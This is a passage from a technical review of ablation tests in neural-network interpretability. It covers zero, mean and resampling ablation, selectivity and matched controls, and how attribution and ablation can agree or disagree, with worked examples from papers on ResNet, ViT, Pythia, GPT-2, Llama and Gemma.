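The experimenter also has to decide how many units to ablate, for example 2 per cent of the layer, or enough to cover 80 per cent of the centroid's total. As with choosing the matching cluster, the experimenter should make this decision using one set of images and measure the effect of the ablation on another.

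### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many examples, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another example. The table shows how ablating u2 with each method affects A in the toy network when half of the images carry the tag.

| Replacement for u2 | A on the tagged image | A on the clean image |
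|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean, which is 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Value from a clean image | 0 | 2 |
| Value from a tagged image | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation removes only the tag's effect, as it should if u2 carries the tag. Mean ablation gives a less clear result because the average includes the tagged images, so it removes half the tag from the tagged image and adds half a tag to the clean one. If only 5 per cent of the images had the tag, the mean would be 0.1 and the result would be close to that of zero ablation.

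Zero works well here because u2 is zero when the tag is absent. Another unit might have a value of 5 on ordinary images and 7 on tagged ones, so setting it to zero removes much more than the tag's effect. Zero may also be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives from that unit, a problem the next section covers. In a planted benchmark, the best replacement is usually the unit's value on the same image without the tag, because nothing else about the image differs.

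Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this kind of replacement on language models. For an input x and a second input x′, they define the effect of a unit with activations a and a′ as

effect = m(x, with a replaced by a′) − m(x)

where m is a measure of the model's behaviour. For example, x could be "The teacher" and x′ "The teachers", and m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If replacing a unit's activation raises m a lot, the unit helps the model choose between the singular and plural verb.

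Running the model separately for every unit is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect as (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a. They found this accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where it underestimated the effect, so they used a version of integrated gradients instead. When the replacement is zero, the simple estimate becomes −a × ∂m/∂a, which is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. Testing clusters this way would only repeat the attribution, so the test has to run the network with the changed activations.

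### Keeping only the cluster units

The opposite test keeps the cluster units and ablates all the others. Ablating the cluster units tests whether the behaviour needs them, and keeping only those units tests whether they are enough to produce it. Marks and colleagues measure the second property with a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the behaviour of the full model, m(C) is the behaviour when only the units in C keep their activations, and m(∅) is the behaviour when every unit has its mean value. If the three values are 4, 3.3 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.8.

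A unit can be necessary for a neuron's response without being enough to produce it. Suppose a neuron computes B = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 3), so that it responds only when the shape and the tag are both present. With u1 = u2 = 2, B is 1. Zeroing either unit reduces B to 0, so both are necessary and neither is enough alone. In the earlier example with three lower units, the second unit alone gives the neuron a value of 6 instead of 16 on the first cluster's images. A test that keeps only the cluster's units should therefore include shared units, even though the subtraction rule leaves them out.

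Marks and colleagues applied both tests to how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. They used features from sparse autoencoders, together with error terms for the part of the activations that the features miss. Fewer than 100 of these components accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. But one set of 86 components, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Ablating only a few features eliminated the performance, so disrupting a behaviour can evidently take far fewer units than reproducing it.

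### Selectivity and matched controls

An ablation that disrupts the cluster's behaviour might disrupt everything else too. Selectivity takes this into account:

selectivity = fall in the behaviour the cluster supposedly drives − fall in other behaviour

Suppose a network has learned a planted tag. The experimenter adds the tag to images of other classes and counts how many the network then assigns to the tag's class. These are the shortcut-driven predictions. The experimenter also measures accuracy on clean images. The figures in this table are invented.

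| Units set to zero | Shortcut-driven predictions | Accuracy on clean images | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92% | |
| Cluster units | 15% | 90% | 75 − 2 = 73 points |
| Matched random units | 86% | 89% | 4 − 3 = 1 point |

The random units show how much damage to expect from ablating any similar set. They should match the cluster units in number, layer and activation size. Many units in a trained network are inactive on most inputs, and zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing, so a control set full of them would make almost any cluster look important. To avoid this, the experimenter can sort the layer's units into bands by their average activation on the test images and draw the random units from the same bands as the cluster units.

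Ablating one random set of units could do unusually little harm, so the experimenter should draw many sets. If the cluster's units were no different from a random set, they would have a 1 in 100 chance of showing higher selectivity than all of 99 random sets.

Comparing a cluster with random sets of units tests whether the attribution method found important units, but it provides little evidence about the clustering. Units with high attribution scores may have large effects however the experimenter groups them. A stricter control set would match the cluster's total attribution but draw units from several clusters. If ablating this mixed set has equally selective effects, grouping the units has added nothing.

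Selectivity can also be high because the ablation has broken the network. In the invented case, suppose there are two equally common classes and the ablated network assigns every image to the non-target class. Shortcut-driven predictions fall from 90 per cent to zero, and clean accuracy falls from 92 to 50 per cent, so selectivity is 90 − 42 = 48 points. The experimenter should therefore report both falls as well as the difference, and check the accuracy for each class.

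### CODEC on ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues ran both tests on ResNet-50. For each ImageNet class, they found the mode whose loading correlated most strongly with the class. They either ablated the mode's top-weighted channels or kept only those channels, then divided the resulting accuracy on the class by the original accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with modes learned from activations and measured the effect on another, randomly chosen class.

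For "black widow", Melander and colleagues ablated 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two most correlated modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across classes, contribution modes needed fewer channels than activation modes to eliminate the target class. The effect became much more selective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. It also held when they changed the autoencoder's size, threshold and random seed.

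These are good results for the ablation test, since the damage is concentrated on the class that the mode represents. The comparison with activation modes also shows that using attributions rather than activations matters. However, the tests include no comparison with matched random channels. Melander and colleagues also chose and tested the modes on images from the same ImageNet validation set, so some of the effect may be specific to those images. This is less of a problem for the comparison with activation modes, because they chose those modes in the same way.

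The results of keeping only a mode's channels are harder to interpret. Melander and colleagues report that the remaining network could accurately classify only the target class. But a network that labeled every picture "black widow" would produce the same result, since it would be right about every black widow and wrong about everything else. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to count how many pictures of other classes the reduced network labels "black widow".

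### Weaker effects in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues repeated the ablations on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them. They ablated three kinds of unit: token features, which hold the running description of each patch; neurons in the MLP blocks, which process each patch separately; and attention outputs, which carry information from other patches.

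In each trial, they paired each of ten random target classes with another random class, using ten images per class. They ablated between 1 and 99 per cent of the most prominent units in the target's mode and plotted the remaining accuracy against the percentage ablated. The area under this curve is close to 0 if accuracy collapses immediately and close to 1 if it stays high throughout. They measured selectivity as the area for the target class minus the area for the other class, so a more negative number means greater selectivity. For example, areas of 0.4 and 0.7 would give −0.3.

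Contribution modes were selective for the token features, especially in the late layers, although less so than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the network, ablating activation modes hurt the other classes more than the target class, even though the modes' correlation with the target kept rising. Someone judging by correlation alone would have favoured activation modes, although their most active units may contribute negatively to the class.

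The effects in the MLP blocks were smaller, but ablating an entire MLP block reduced accuracy by only about 10 per cent because the token features carry information around it, so the best possible score was about −0.1. Both types of mode came close to this at layer 10, and contribution modes did better in the layers leading up to it. In the last layers, neither type had much effect, although both still correlated strongly with the classes. For the attention outputs, contribution modes reached roughly half the possible effect in the last few layers, while activation modes had almost no effect.

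A small effect from ablating a cluster's units in one block of a transformer is weak evidence against the cluster. The experimenter should first ablate the whole block to find out how large an effect is possible.

### ADAG and the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues set each of ADAG's clusters to zero in turn and recorded the most likely answers to questions about state capitals. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Zeroing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" (C2) changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" (C44) reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Zeroing a cluster that supposedly suppresses southern capitals (C59) raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent.

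These changes fit the labels well. Without C2, the model still finds the right state but names the state instead of its capital. Without C44, it becomes much less certain which state the question is about.

Most clusters had little effect on their own. Of the 25 clusters with results for this question, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points. Many had labels such as "Hawaii Hilo", and a cluster for Hawaii should not affect a question about Dallas. The right test for that cluster is a question about Hilo. In other cases, the remaining neurons may have compensated for the missing ones.

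Probabilities near 100 per cent can also make an effect look small. Zeroing C59 changes the probability of "Austin" by only 1.9 points, compared with 43.8 for C44. The difference is smaller in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 3.3 at a probability of 96.5 per cent and 4.1 at 98.4 per cent. C59's effect is then 0.8, about a quarter of C44's 3.2.

Arora and colleagues also give results for two other questions, whose answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. The table shows the probability of the correct capital. The starting values for Sacramento and Atlanta are estimates based on the ablations that changed the probability least. A dash means the results for that question don't include the cluster.

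| Cluster set to zero | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | about 94% | about 34% |
| C2, "capital city first token" | at most 0.2% | at most 0.5% | at most 0.2% |
| C7, "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | 93.8% | 15.9% |
| C1, "state name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| C44, "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | – | – |
| C59, suppresses southern capitals | 98.4% | – | 26.6% |

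C2 had the same effect on all three questions, which is much stronger evidence than an effect on a single prompt. C59 did not have a consistent effect. If C59 suppresses southern capitals, zeroing it should make "Atlanta" more likely, but it made "Atlanta" less likely and "Georgia" more likely. The clusters for particular places also varied in importance. Zeroing "Georgia Savannah" reduced "Atlanta" to 5.5 per cent, but zeroing "Los Angeles California" reduced "Sacramento" to 89.1 per cent.

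Zeroing the other clusters is a rough control, since it shows that the model can lose many groups of neurons without changing its answer. These clusters don't match C2 in size or activation, so it would still be useful to test random sets of neurons that do. Arora and colleagues also found clusters in the same model that affected how often it gave harmful medical advice.

### Neurons for masculine and feminine words

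Studies that choose units without clustering attributions face the same questions about selectivity and controls. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons that represent gender in GPT-2 large, an older language model. To find "male" neurons, they averaged the model's internal representations of 2,000 sentences with male stereotypes into one vector and fed it back into the model. They then switched off one neuron at a time and ranked the neurons by how much more this changed the probabilities of masculine words than of feminine ones. They found "female" neurons in the same way, with the roles reversed.

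To test the neurons, they gave the model short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They counted an answer as male if masculine words had a higher total probability than feminine words as the next word, and as female otherwise. In another experiment, they used k-means to cluster all the neurons by how strongly each responded to the averaged vector, then switched off the cluster with the largest average effect on gendered words.

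| Neurons set to zero | Correct on male biographies | Correct on female biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| Top cluster of 2 | 87.9% | 52.3% |
| Top cluster of 100 | 16.8% | 9.7% |

Switching off 11 individually ranked male neurons lowers accuracy by 93.4 points on male biographies and raises it by 4.1 on female ones, which gives a very high selectivity of 97.5 points. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the balance between masculine and feminine words, but it doesn't show whether they also affect unrelated abilities. The model has only two possible answers, so anything that makes masculine words less likely produces more female answers. A model that always answered "female" would score 0 per cent on male biographies and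 100 per cent on female ones, and the ablated model comes close to that. Checking for effects on unrelated abilities would require a different test, such as predicting words in ordinary text.

Ablating the clusters reduced accuracy for both genders, so its effect was much less selective. This provides little evidence about clusters of attributions, because Kavuri and colleagues grouped the neurons by a single activation each. The clusters were also far larger than the set of 11 neurons in the other test. GPT-2 large has about 184,000 neurons of this type, so even with 100 clusters, the average cluster would contain more than 1,800. The lowest scores are also hard to explain. Always guessing the same gender would give an average accuracy of 50 per cent, but ablating the top one of 100 clusters left an average of 13 per cent. Either the ablated model usually chose the wrong gender, or the scoring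 in this experiment differed from the stated rule.

Kavuri and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to hate speech. Switching off ten of them reduced the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences to about 0.0005 per cent. Switching off ten neurons chosen by the size of their weights left it at 98.7 per cent. The choice of neurons therefore mattered. However, they report no such test on harmless sentences, so the first ten neurons might be essential for finishing any sentence.

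### Features that a probe reads and features that the model uses

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing features, using the same number of features for each. The researchers studied a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Their probe distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, even when the model is told to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express one layer's activations as 16,384 features.

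Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first score, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weights and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, measures how strongly the probe would respond to the feature. The second is the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to the feature's activation. Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same in both rankings. To get a large enough "shared" set, they lengthened both lists until enough features appeared in both.

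They also trained a mask to select the features that contributed most to the probe's output, accounting for how active each feature was. For each set, they subtracted the features' contributions from the model's activations and counted how many answers flipped between True and False. Every set in the table has 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
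|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the trained mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model always answered True or False, so the flips did not come from broken output. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, hardly more than removing the 16 features chosen by the mask.

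The random set is a weak control because Tiwari and colleagues matched the number of features but not their activation. Few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active on any one input, so removing 16 random ones often removes almost nothing. Comparing the shared features with the probe's top-ranked features is more useful. Removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers, even though they made up only 5.7 per cent of the activation vector's length and the probe's features made up 13.9 per cent. The amount of activation removed therefore cannot explain why the shared features had the larger effect.

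The gradient ranking may have done poorly because a feature can have a steep gradient while its activation is zero, and removing such a feature has no effect. Multiplying the gradient by the activation would give that feature a score of zero, so this result is not a fair test of the attribution vectors used by methods such as PURE.

Two further results show why a flip rate needs careful interpretation. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so the ablation pushed the model towards answering "False" rather than making it more honest. The flip rate also depended on the number of features removed. It rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared features and then fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. An experimenter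 who tested only the largest set would have greatly underestimated the effect of removing the smaller ones.

When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the sets stayed in the same order but the gap narrowed. Ablating the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and ablating the features specific to the probe ranking flipped 8.5 per cent. The main results also come from a single layer of one model.

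### Removing a built-in gender shortcut

The SHIFT experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* combines an ablation with a shortcut whose location is known. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, again from Bias in Bios. They selected the training examples so that all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On the project page, they call this a worst-case scenario, since nothing in the training data shows that profession matters and gender doesn't.

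Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the features with the largest effect on the classifier. A person looked at what each feature responded to and marked 55 as irrelevant to the profession, and the researchers set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of men and women from both professions. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from their figures if the four groups are the same size. If P is the accuracy for profession and G is the accuracy for gender, the classifier is right about P + G − 50 per cent of the biographies that fit the training pattern and P − G + 50 per cent of those that break it.

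| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Correct on male professors and female nurses | Correct on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

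Before the ablation, the classifier followed gender instead of profession on 75.5 per cent of the biographies that broke the pattern. Afterwards it did so on 15.5 per cent, a fall of 60 points. Accuracy on the other biographies fell by 6.8 points, so selectivity is about 53 points. Some of that loss of accuracy is expected, because gender had been helping the classifier there. These results are strong evidence that the 55 features accounted for most of the shortcut.

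It is weaker evidence that the features form a complex mechanism. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports the effect of removing only some of the 55 features. Ten of them come from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but has not yet combined it with the others. Removing all 55 gave an accuracy of 88.5 per cent for profession and 76 per cent for the worst of the four groups. Removing only the ten embedding features gave 85.6 and 72.3 per cent, and removing only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent.

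The post also reports training a new classifier on an early layer after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. This classifier reached 93.7 per cent without any ablation. The post concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that the method is bad. A cluster could similarly pass an ablation test because a few units that detect particular words account for most of the effect. Ablating parts of the cluster separately would reveal this.

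The choice of which other behaviour to check can also make the test harder. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed stereotype-linked features from Gemma-2-9B and checked whether the model could still recognise the demographic group that a name suggests. This is more demanding than checking general accuracy, because stereotyping and name recognition both depend on information about demographic groups. Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming name recognition. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better.

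## Why attribution and ablation can agree or disagree for the wrong reasons

When a unit's effect is close to linear, an ablation test measures nearly the same thing as the attribution scores behind a cluster, even though the experimenter changes the network and reruns it instead of computing a derivative. Agreement between the two then adds little evidence that the cluster reflects a real mechanism. When the network has several routes to the same answer, both methods can miss units that matter.

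### Attribution scores predict zero ablation

Let y be an output of the network and hⱼ the activation of hidden unit j. A small change δ in the activation changes y by about δ × ∂y/∂hⱼ. Zeroing the unit is the change δ = −hⱼ, so the fall in y is

y − y(hⱼ = 0) ≈ hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

The right-hand side is gradient times activation, which is the unit's attribution score when y is the target. The two sides match exactly if y is linear in hⱼ. If y = hⱼ² and hⱼ = 2, the score is 4 × 2 = 8, but zeroing the unit lowers y by only 4.

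Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this error to the term ½δ²y″, where y″ is the rate at which the gradient changes. For y = h² the term equals 4, which is the whole gap. The term takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. They also find that the curvature comes mostly from the layers after the unit, so the unit's own nonlinearity is of little use for predicting when the estimate will fail.

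The estimate is often good in practice. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) zeroed single sparse-autoencoder features in four language models. When the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The clusters' centroids therefore partly determine the result of ablating a cluster's units. Suppose two clusters of images have centroids (4, 1) and (1, 4), with y as the target. If y is roughly linear, zeroing the first unit lowers y by about 4 on the first cluster's images and by about 1 on the second's. The selectivity is the difference between these drops, about 3, and can be calculated from the centroids without running the ablation.

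Ablation can have a selective effect even when the clusters aren't distinct. In the toy network, zeroing u2 still had a selective effect when the tag's strength varied continuously and k-means had just split the range in half.

This limits what some published ablations can show. CODEC scores channels by their contribution to the highest class score, so ablating its top channels should hurt that class more than ablating the most active channels. The experiment confirms that the scores measure influence on the output, but it gives less support to the claim that each mode is a separate mechanism.

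When clusters are built from attributions to a hidden neuron's activation, as PURE's are, an ablation test that measures the output is less likely to merely repeat the attribution. Suppose the neuron's activation is A = u1 + u2 and the output is y = A − u2, because u2 also reaches the output by a second route. With u1 = u2 = 2, the attribution vector for A is (2, 2). Zeroing u2 lowers A from 4 to 2 but leaves y at 2, so u2 fails a test on the output although its attribution to A was correct. Measuring A instead would reveal almost nothing new, because the attribution score already gives the unit's contribution to A.

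### Tests that can still fail

Testing on held-out images removes part of the circularity, because it shows whether units chosen on one set of images also matter on another. But the first-order link between attribution and ablation holds on the new images too, so if the experimenter assigns those images to clusters by their attribution vectors, the ablation result is again largely predictable. The test is harder to pass if the experimenter assigns them by something else, such as whether they carry the planted tag.

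Another type of ablation replaces a unit's value with its value on a clean version of the same image. Suppose the earlier unit, with a value of 5 on ordinary images and 7 on tagged ones, feeds the output with a weight of 1. On a tagged image, its attribution score is 7 and zeroing it lowers the output by 7, but substituting its clean value lowers the output by only 2. A unit can therefore rank near the top by attribution and still contribute little to the shortcut. If the attribution method used the same clean image as its baseline, its score would also be 2, and the agreement with ablation would again be circular.

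A planted behaviour gives the most independent test. The experimenter can cluster only images of the target class and then count shortcut-driven predictions on tagged images of other classes, so the test images play no part in the clustering. The experimenter also measures changes in the network's decision rather than the score that the attributions explained. This test requires a network with a confirmed shortcut, so it can't be used for a cluster whose behaviour nobody planted.

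For any zero ablation, the experimenter can also report the sum of the ablated units' attribution scores beside the measured fall. If the two are close, the ablation has mostly repeated the attribution. A large gap suggests curvature or interactions between units, which are worth investigating.

Some methods improve attributions by measuring a few ablation effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured 256 neurons per layer and used the typical error to adjust the scores of the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure the highest-scoring neurons. The corrected scores estimate each unit's effect better, but they depend more on ablation, so the same kind of ablation is an even weaker test of clusters built from them.

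### A saturated output

Attribution and ablation can also agree that a unit is irrelevant when it isn't. Let

y = min(1, u1 + u2), with u1 = u2 = 1

The sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either unit doesn't change the output and both gradients are zero. Gradient times activation therefore gives the attribution vector (0, 0).

| Units set to zero | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|
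| None | 1 | |
| u1 | 1 | 0 |
| u2 | 1 | 0 |
| u1 and u2 | 0 | 1 |

The single ablations and the gradient scores match exactly because both are zero, yet only these two units produce y. Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't help because the function's curvature is also zero at this point.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does better. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both units equal α and y = min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to each unit is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each unit scores the average, 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is how much y falls when both units are zeroed. They disagree with the single ablations, which give 0 because either unit alone keeps y at 1, so here the disagreement reflects the units' redundancy.

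Saturation also distorts the clustering. With gradient times activation, an image that saturates y and an image on which neither unit is active both get a zero vector, so k-means puts them together. Cosine similarity is undefined for both.

The remedy is to use integrated gradients and ablate all of a cluster's units at once. Integrated gradients requires computing a gradient at many points along the path, which Zhang and Wang estimate takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Joint ablation takes little compute if both units are in the same cluster. If the clustering has separated them, ablating either cluster alone shows no effect, and the experimenter has to try combinations of units, of which there can be many, since 20 units form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets.

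Restoring units finds redundant ones with less computation. With both units at zero, y is 0, and restoring either one returns y to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate. They prove that restoring units one at a time finds every input to an OR gate, while removing them one at a time can miss some. The reverse is true of AND gates, such as the neuron B = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 3), which needs both of its inputs. Running both tests roughly doubles the computation. The proofs concern idealised gates, though, and a real unit's effect may fall between the two types.

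### Backups that look irrelevant

A backup unit can be even harder to find than a saturated one. Suppose y = max(p, b) with p = 2 and b = 1. The gradient with respect to b is zero, and zeroing b changes nothing, so b looks the same as a unit that has no connection to y. Zeroing p lowers y from 2 to 1 instead of to 0, because y then equals b.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network may not be enough to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen primary set of units, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. In the example, ablating b has no effect in the intact network and an effect of 1 after p is removed.

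They tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that supply the right name in sentences about one person giving something to another. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads make up for most of the loss. The area under the ROC curve for finding these eight among 141 heads was 0.60 for single ablation, 0.67 for the best gradient method using only the intact network, and 0.94 for conditional co-ablation. Gradients computed after removing the three heads reached 0.77, and a gradient method that compared the network before and after removal did almost as well as conditional co-ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area for conditional co-ablation fell to about 0.40, so the method was not simply detecting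 heads that matter in any damaged model.

To apply this to a cluster, the experimenter would treat its units as the primary set. This takes two runs for every candidate unit on top of the original ablation, and it finds backups only for that cluster. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related check, which removes the circuit found and repeats the whole search. The second search found almost nothing in any of the four models, but it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

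### Later layers that compensate

Whole layers can compensate, as well as individual heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. They compared each layer's direct effect, measured with everything after the layer held fixed, with its total effect, measured with later layers free to respond.

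Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer that directly adds 10 to the right answer's logit seem to add only about 3.

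Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later units oppose the signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Ablation can therefore change the output by less than the signal's direct contribution, even if no unit switches on to compensate. For example, let y = c + r, with r = −0.7c. When c is 10, r is −7 and y is 3. Setting c to zero lowers y by only 3, although c directly contributes 10.

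To test this, Ahmad and colleagues took four language models that judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, and varied their signal in steps. Of 81 later units, 68 had responses that fitted a straight line with a clear slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have produced a bend. They report the same pattern in heads from the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, so the two papers disagree about whether its backups are dormant. The straight-line result comes mainly from one task and covers only signal strengths between the normal value and its opposite. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) offers some support, reporting that layers correct one another even without ablation.

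Agreement between attribution and ablation doesn't rule out compensation. When r constantly opposes c, the gradient includes the path through r, so gradient times activation gives c a score of 10 × 0.3 = 3, the same as the ablation. When b is a true backup for p, as in max(p, b), gradient times activation gives p a score of 2, but ablating p lowers the output by only 1.

One remedy is to hold the later units at their original values while ablating the cluster. In the kind of case Ahmad and colleagues describe, r stays at −7 and y falls from 3 to −7, which shows the cluster's full contribution of 10. However, this measures only the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct ones, so freezing everything after an early cluster would make it look useless. The experimenter should report both the direct and the total effect.

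### Activations the network never meets

Ablation can also make a useless unit look important. Suppose that

y = s − ReLU(3 − h)

and that h lies between 4 and 6 on every real image. The ReLU is then always zero, so h never affects y. Setting h to zero makes the ReLU equal to 3 and lowers y by 3. The unit appears to matter only because the ablation gave it a value that the network never meets.

Gradient times activation correctly gives h a score of zero here. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives it a score of 3, because the path from 0 to h passes through the same unnatural values. Integrated gradients handled saturation correctly, but here it agrees with a misleading ablation because both use zero as the reference value.

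Ahmad and colleagues provide a way to measure how extreme a replacement is. For a neuron with one value on a true statement and another on its false counterpart, let m be the midpoint and Δ the false value minus the true one. Replacing the neuron's value on the true statement with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is 1 for the neuron's own value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for its value on the false statement. If its own value is 5 and its value on the false statement is 3, the midpoint is 4, and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−2) = −4. Zeroing therefore does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the neuron four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would.

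Replacing h with its mean or with its value on another image avoids the problem in the example, because both lie between 4 and 6. The drawbacks are noise and extra runs. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation because single replacements varied so much. Drawing values separately for several units can produce unnatural combinations. If two units always have the same value, giving them values from different images creates a state that never occurs. Taking all the values from the same image prevents this, at least among the ablated units.

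### What discovery scores miss

Researchers often choose units by how their activations vary with a behaviour, without computing gradients. Guo and colleagues asked whether such scores can predict the effect of an intervention. One score they studied, FDFI, ranks features by how much they help predict the output, allowing for dependence between features. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first hardly changed that probability, while zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

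They then compared two predictions of an intervention's effect. One comes from a probe, here a straight line fitted to activations and outputs across prompts. The other is the first-order effect, which multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient and averages over prompts. The difference between them is exactly

probe's prediction − first-order effect = slope error + omitted units − covariance

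- The slope error arises because the probe fits one line across different prompts, while the intervention depends on the slope at each prompt. The two can differ when the response is curved.
- The omitted-units term covers activations that vary together. Suppose two units always have the same value and only the second affects the output. A probe that sees only the first predicts an effect of 1 for each unit of change, but changing the first alone does nothing.
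- The covariance arises when an ablation changes the activation most on the prompts where the output is most sensitive. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on one prompt in ten, with a gradient of 1 there, and both are zero elsewhere. Zeroing it lowers the output by 1 on average. Multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average gradient of 0.1 predicts a fall of only 0.1.

For features chosen by FDFI, the typical first-order effect of a fixed change was only 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied. In GPT-2 and both Gemma models, about a third of the chosen features had a noticeable first-order effect when zeroed, although the probe predicted almost no effect. Most of these features were never active at the final token, the only position the probe read.

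Guo and colleagues also prove that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally, no statistic based on natural activations and outputs can determine its effect. More data of the same kind may not overcome this limit. Each of their groups of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the activations in a group varied in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside those directions.

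Clusters of activations therefore need an ablation test more than clusters of attributions do, and they are less likely to pass one. Guo and colleagues found that feature sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe. The first-order link predicts this result, since the gradient estimates the effect that the test measures. But when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum activation, the real effect usually differed from the first-order estimate by more than half.

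### Massive activations

A large ablation effect can also come from how researchers divide the network into units. In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can place up to 99.9 per cent of a layer's variance along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can build that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one.

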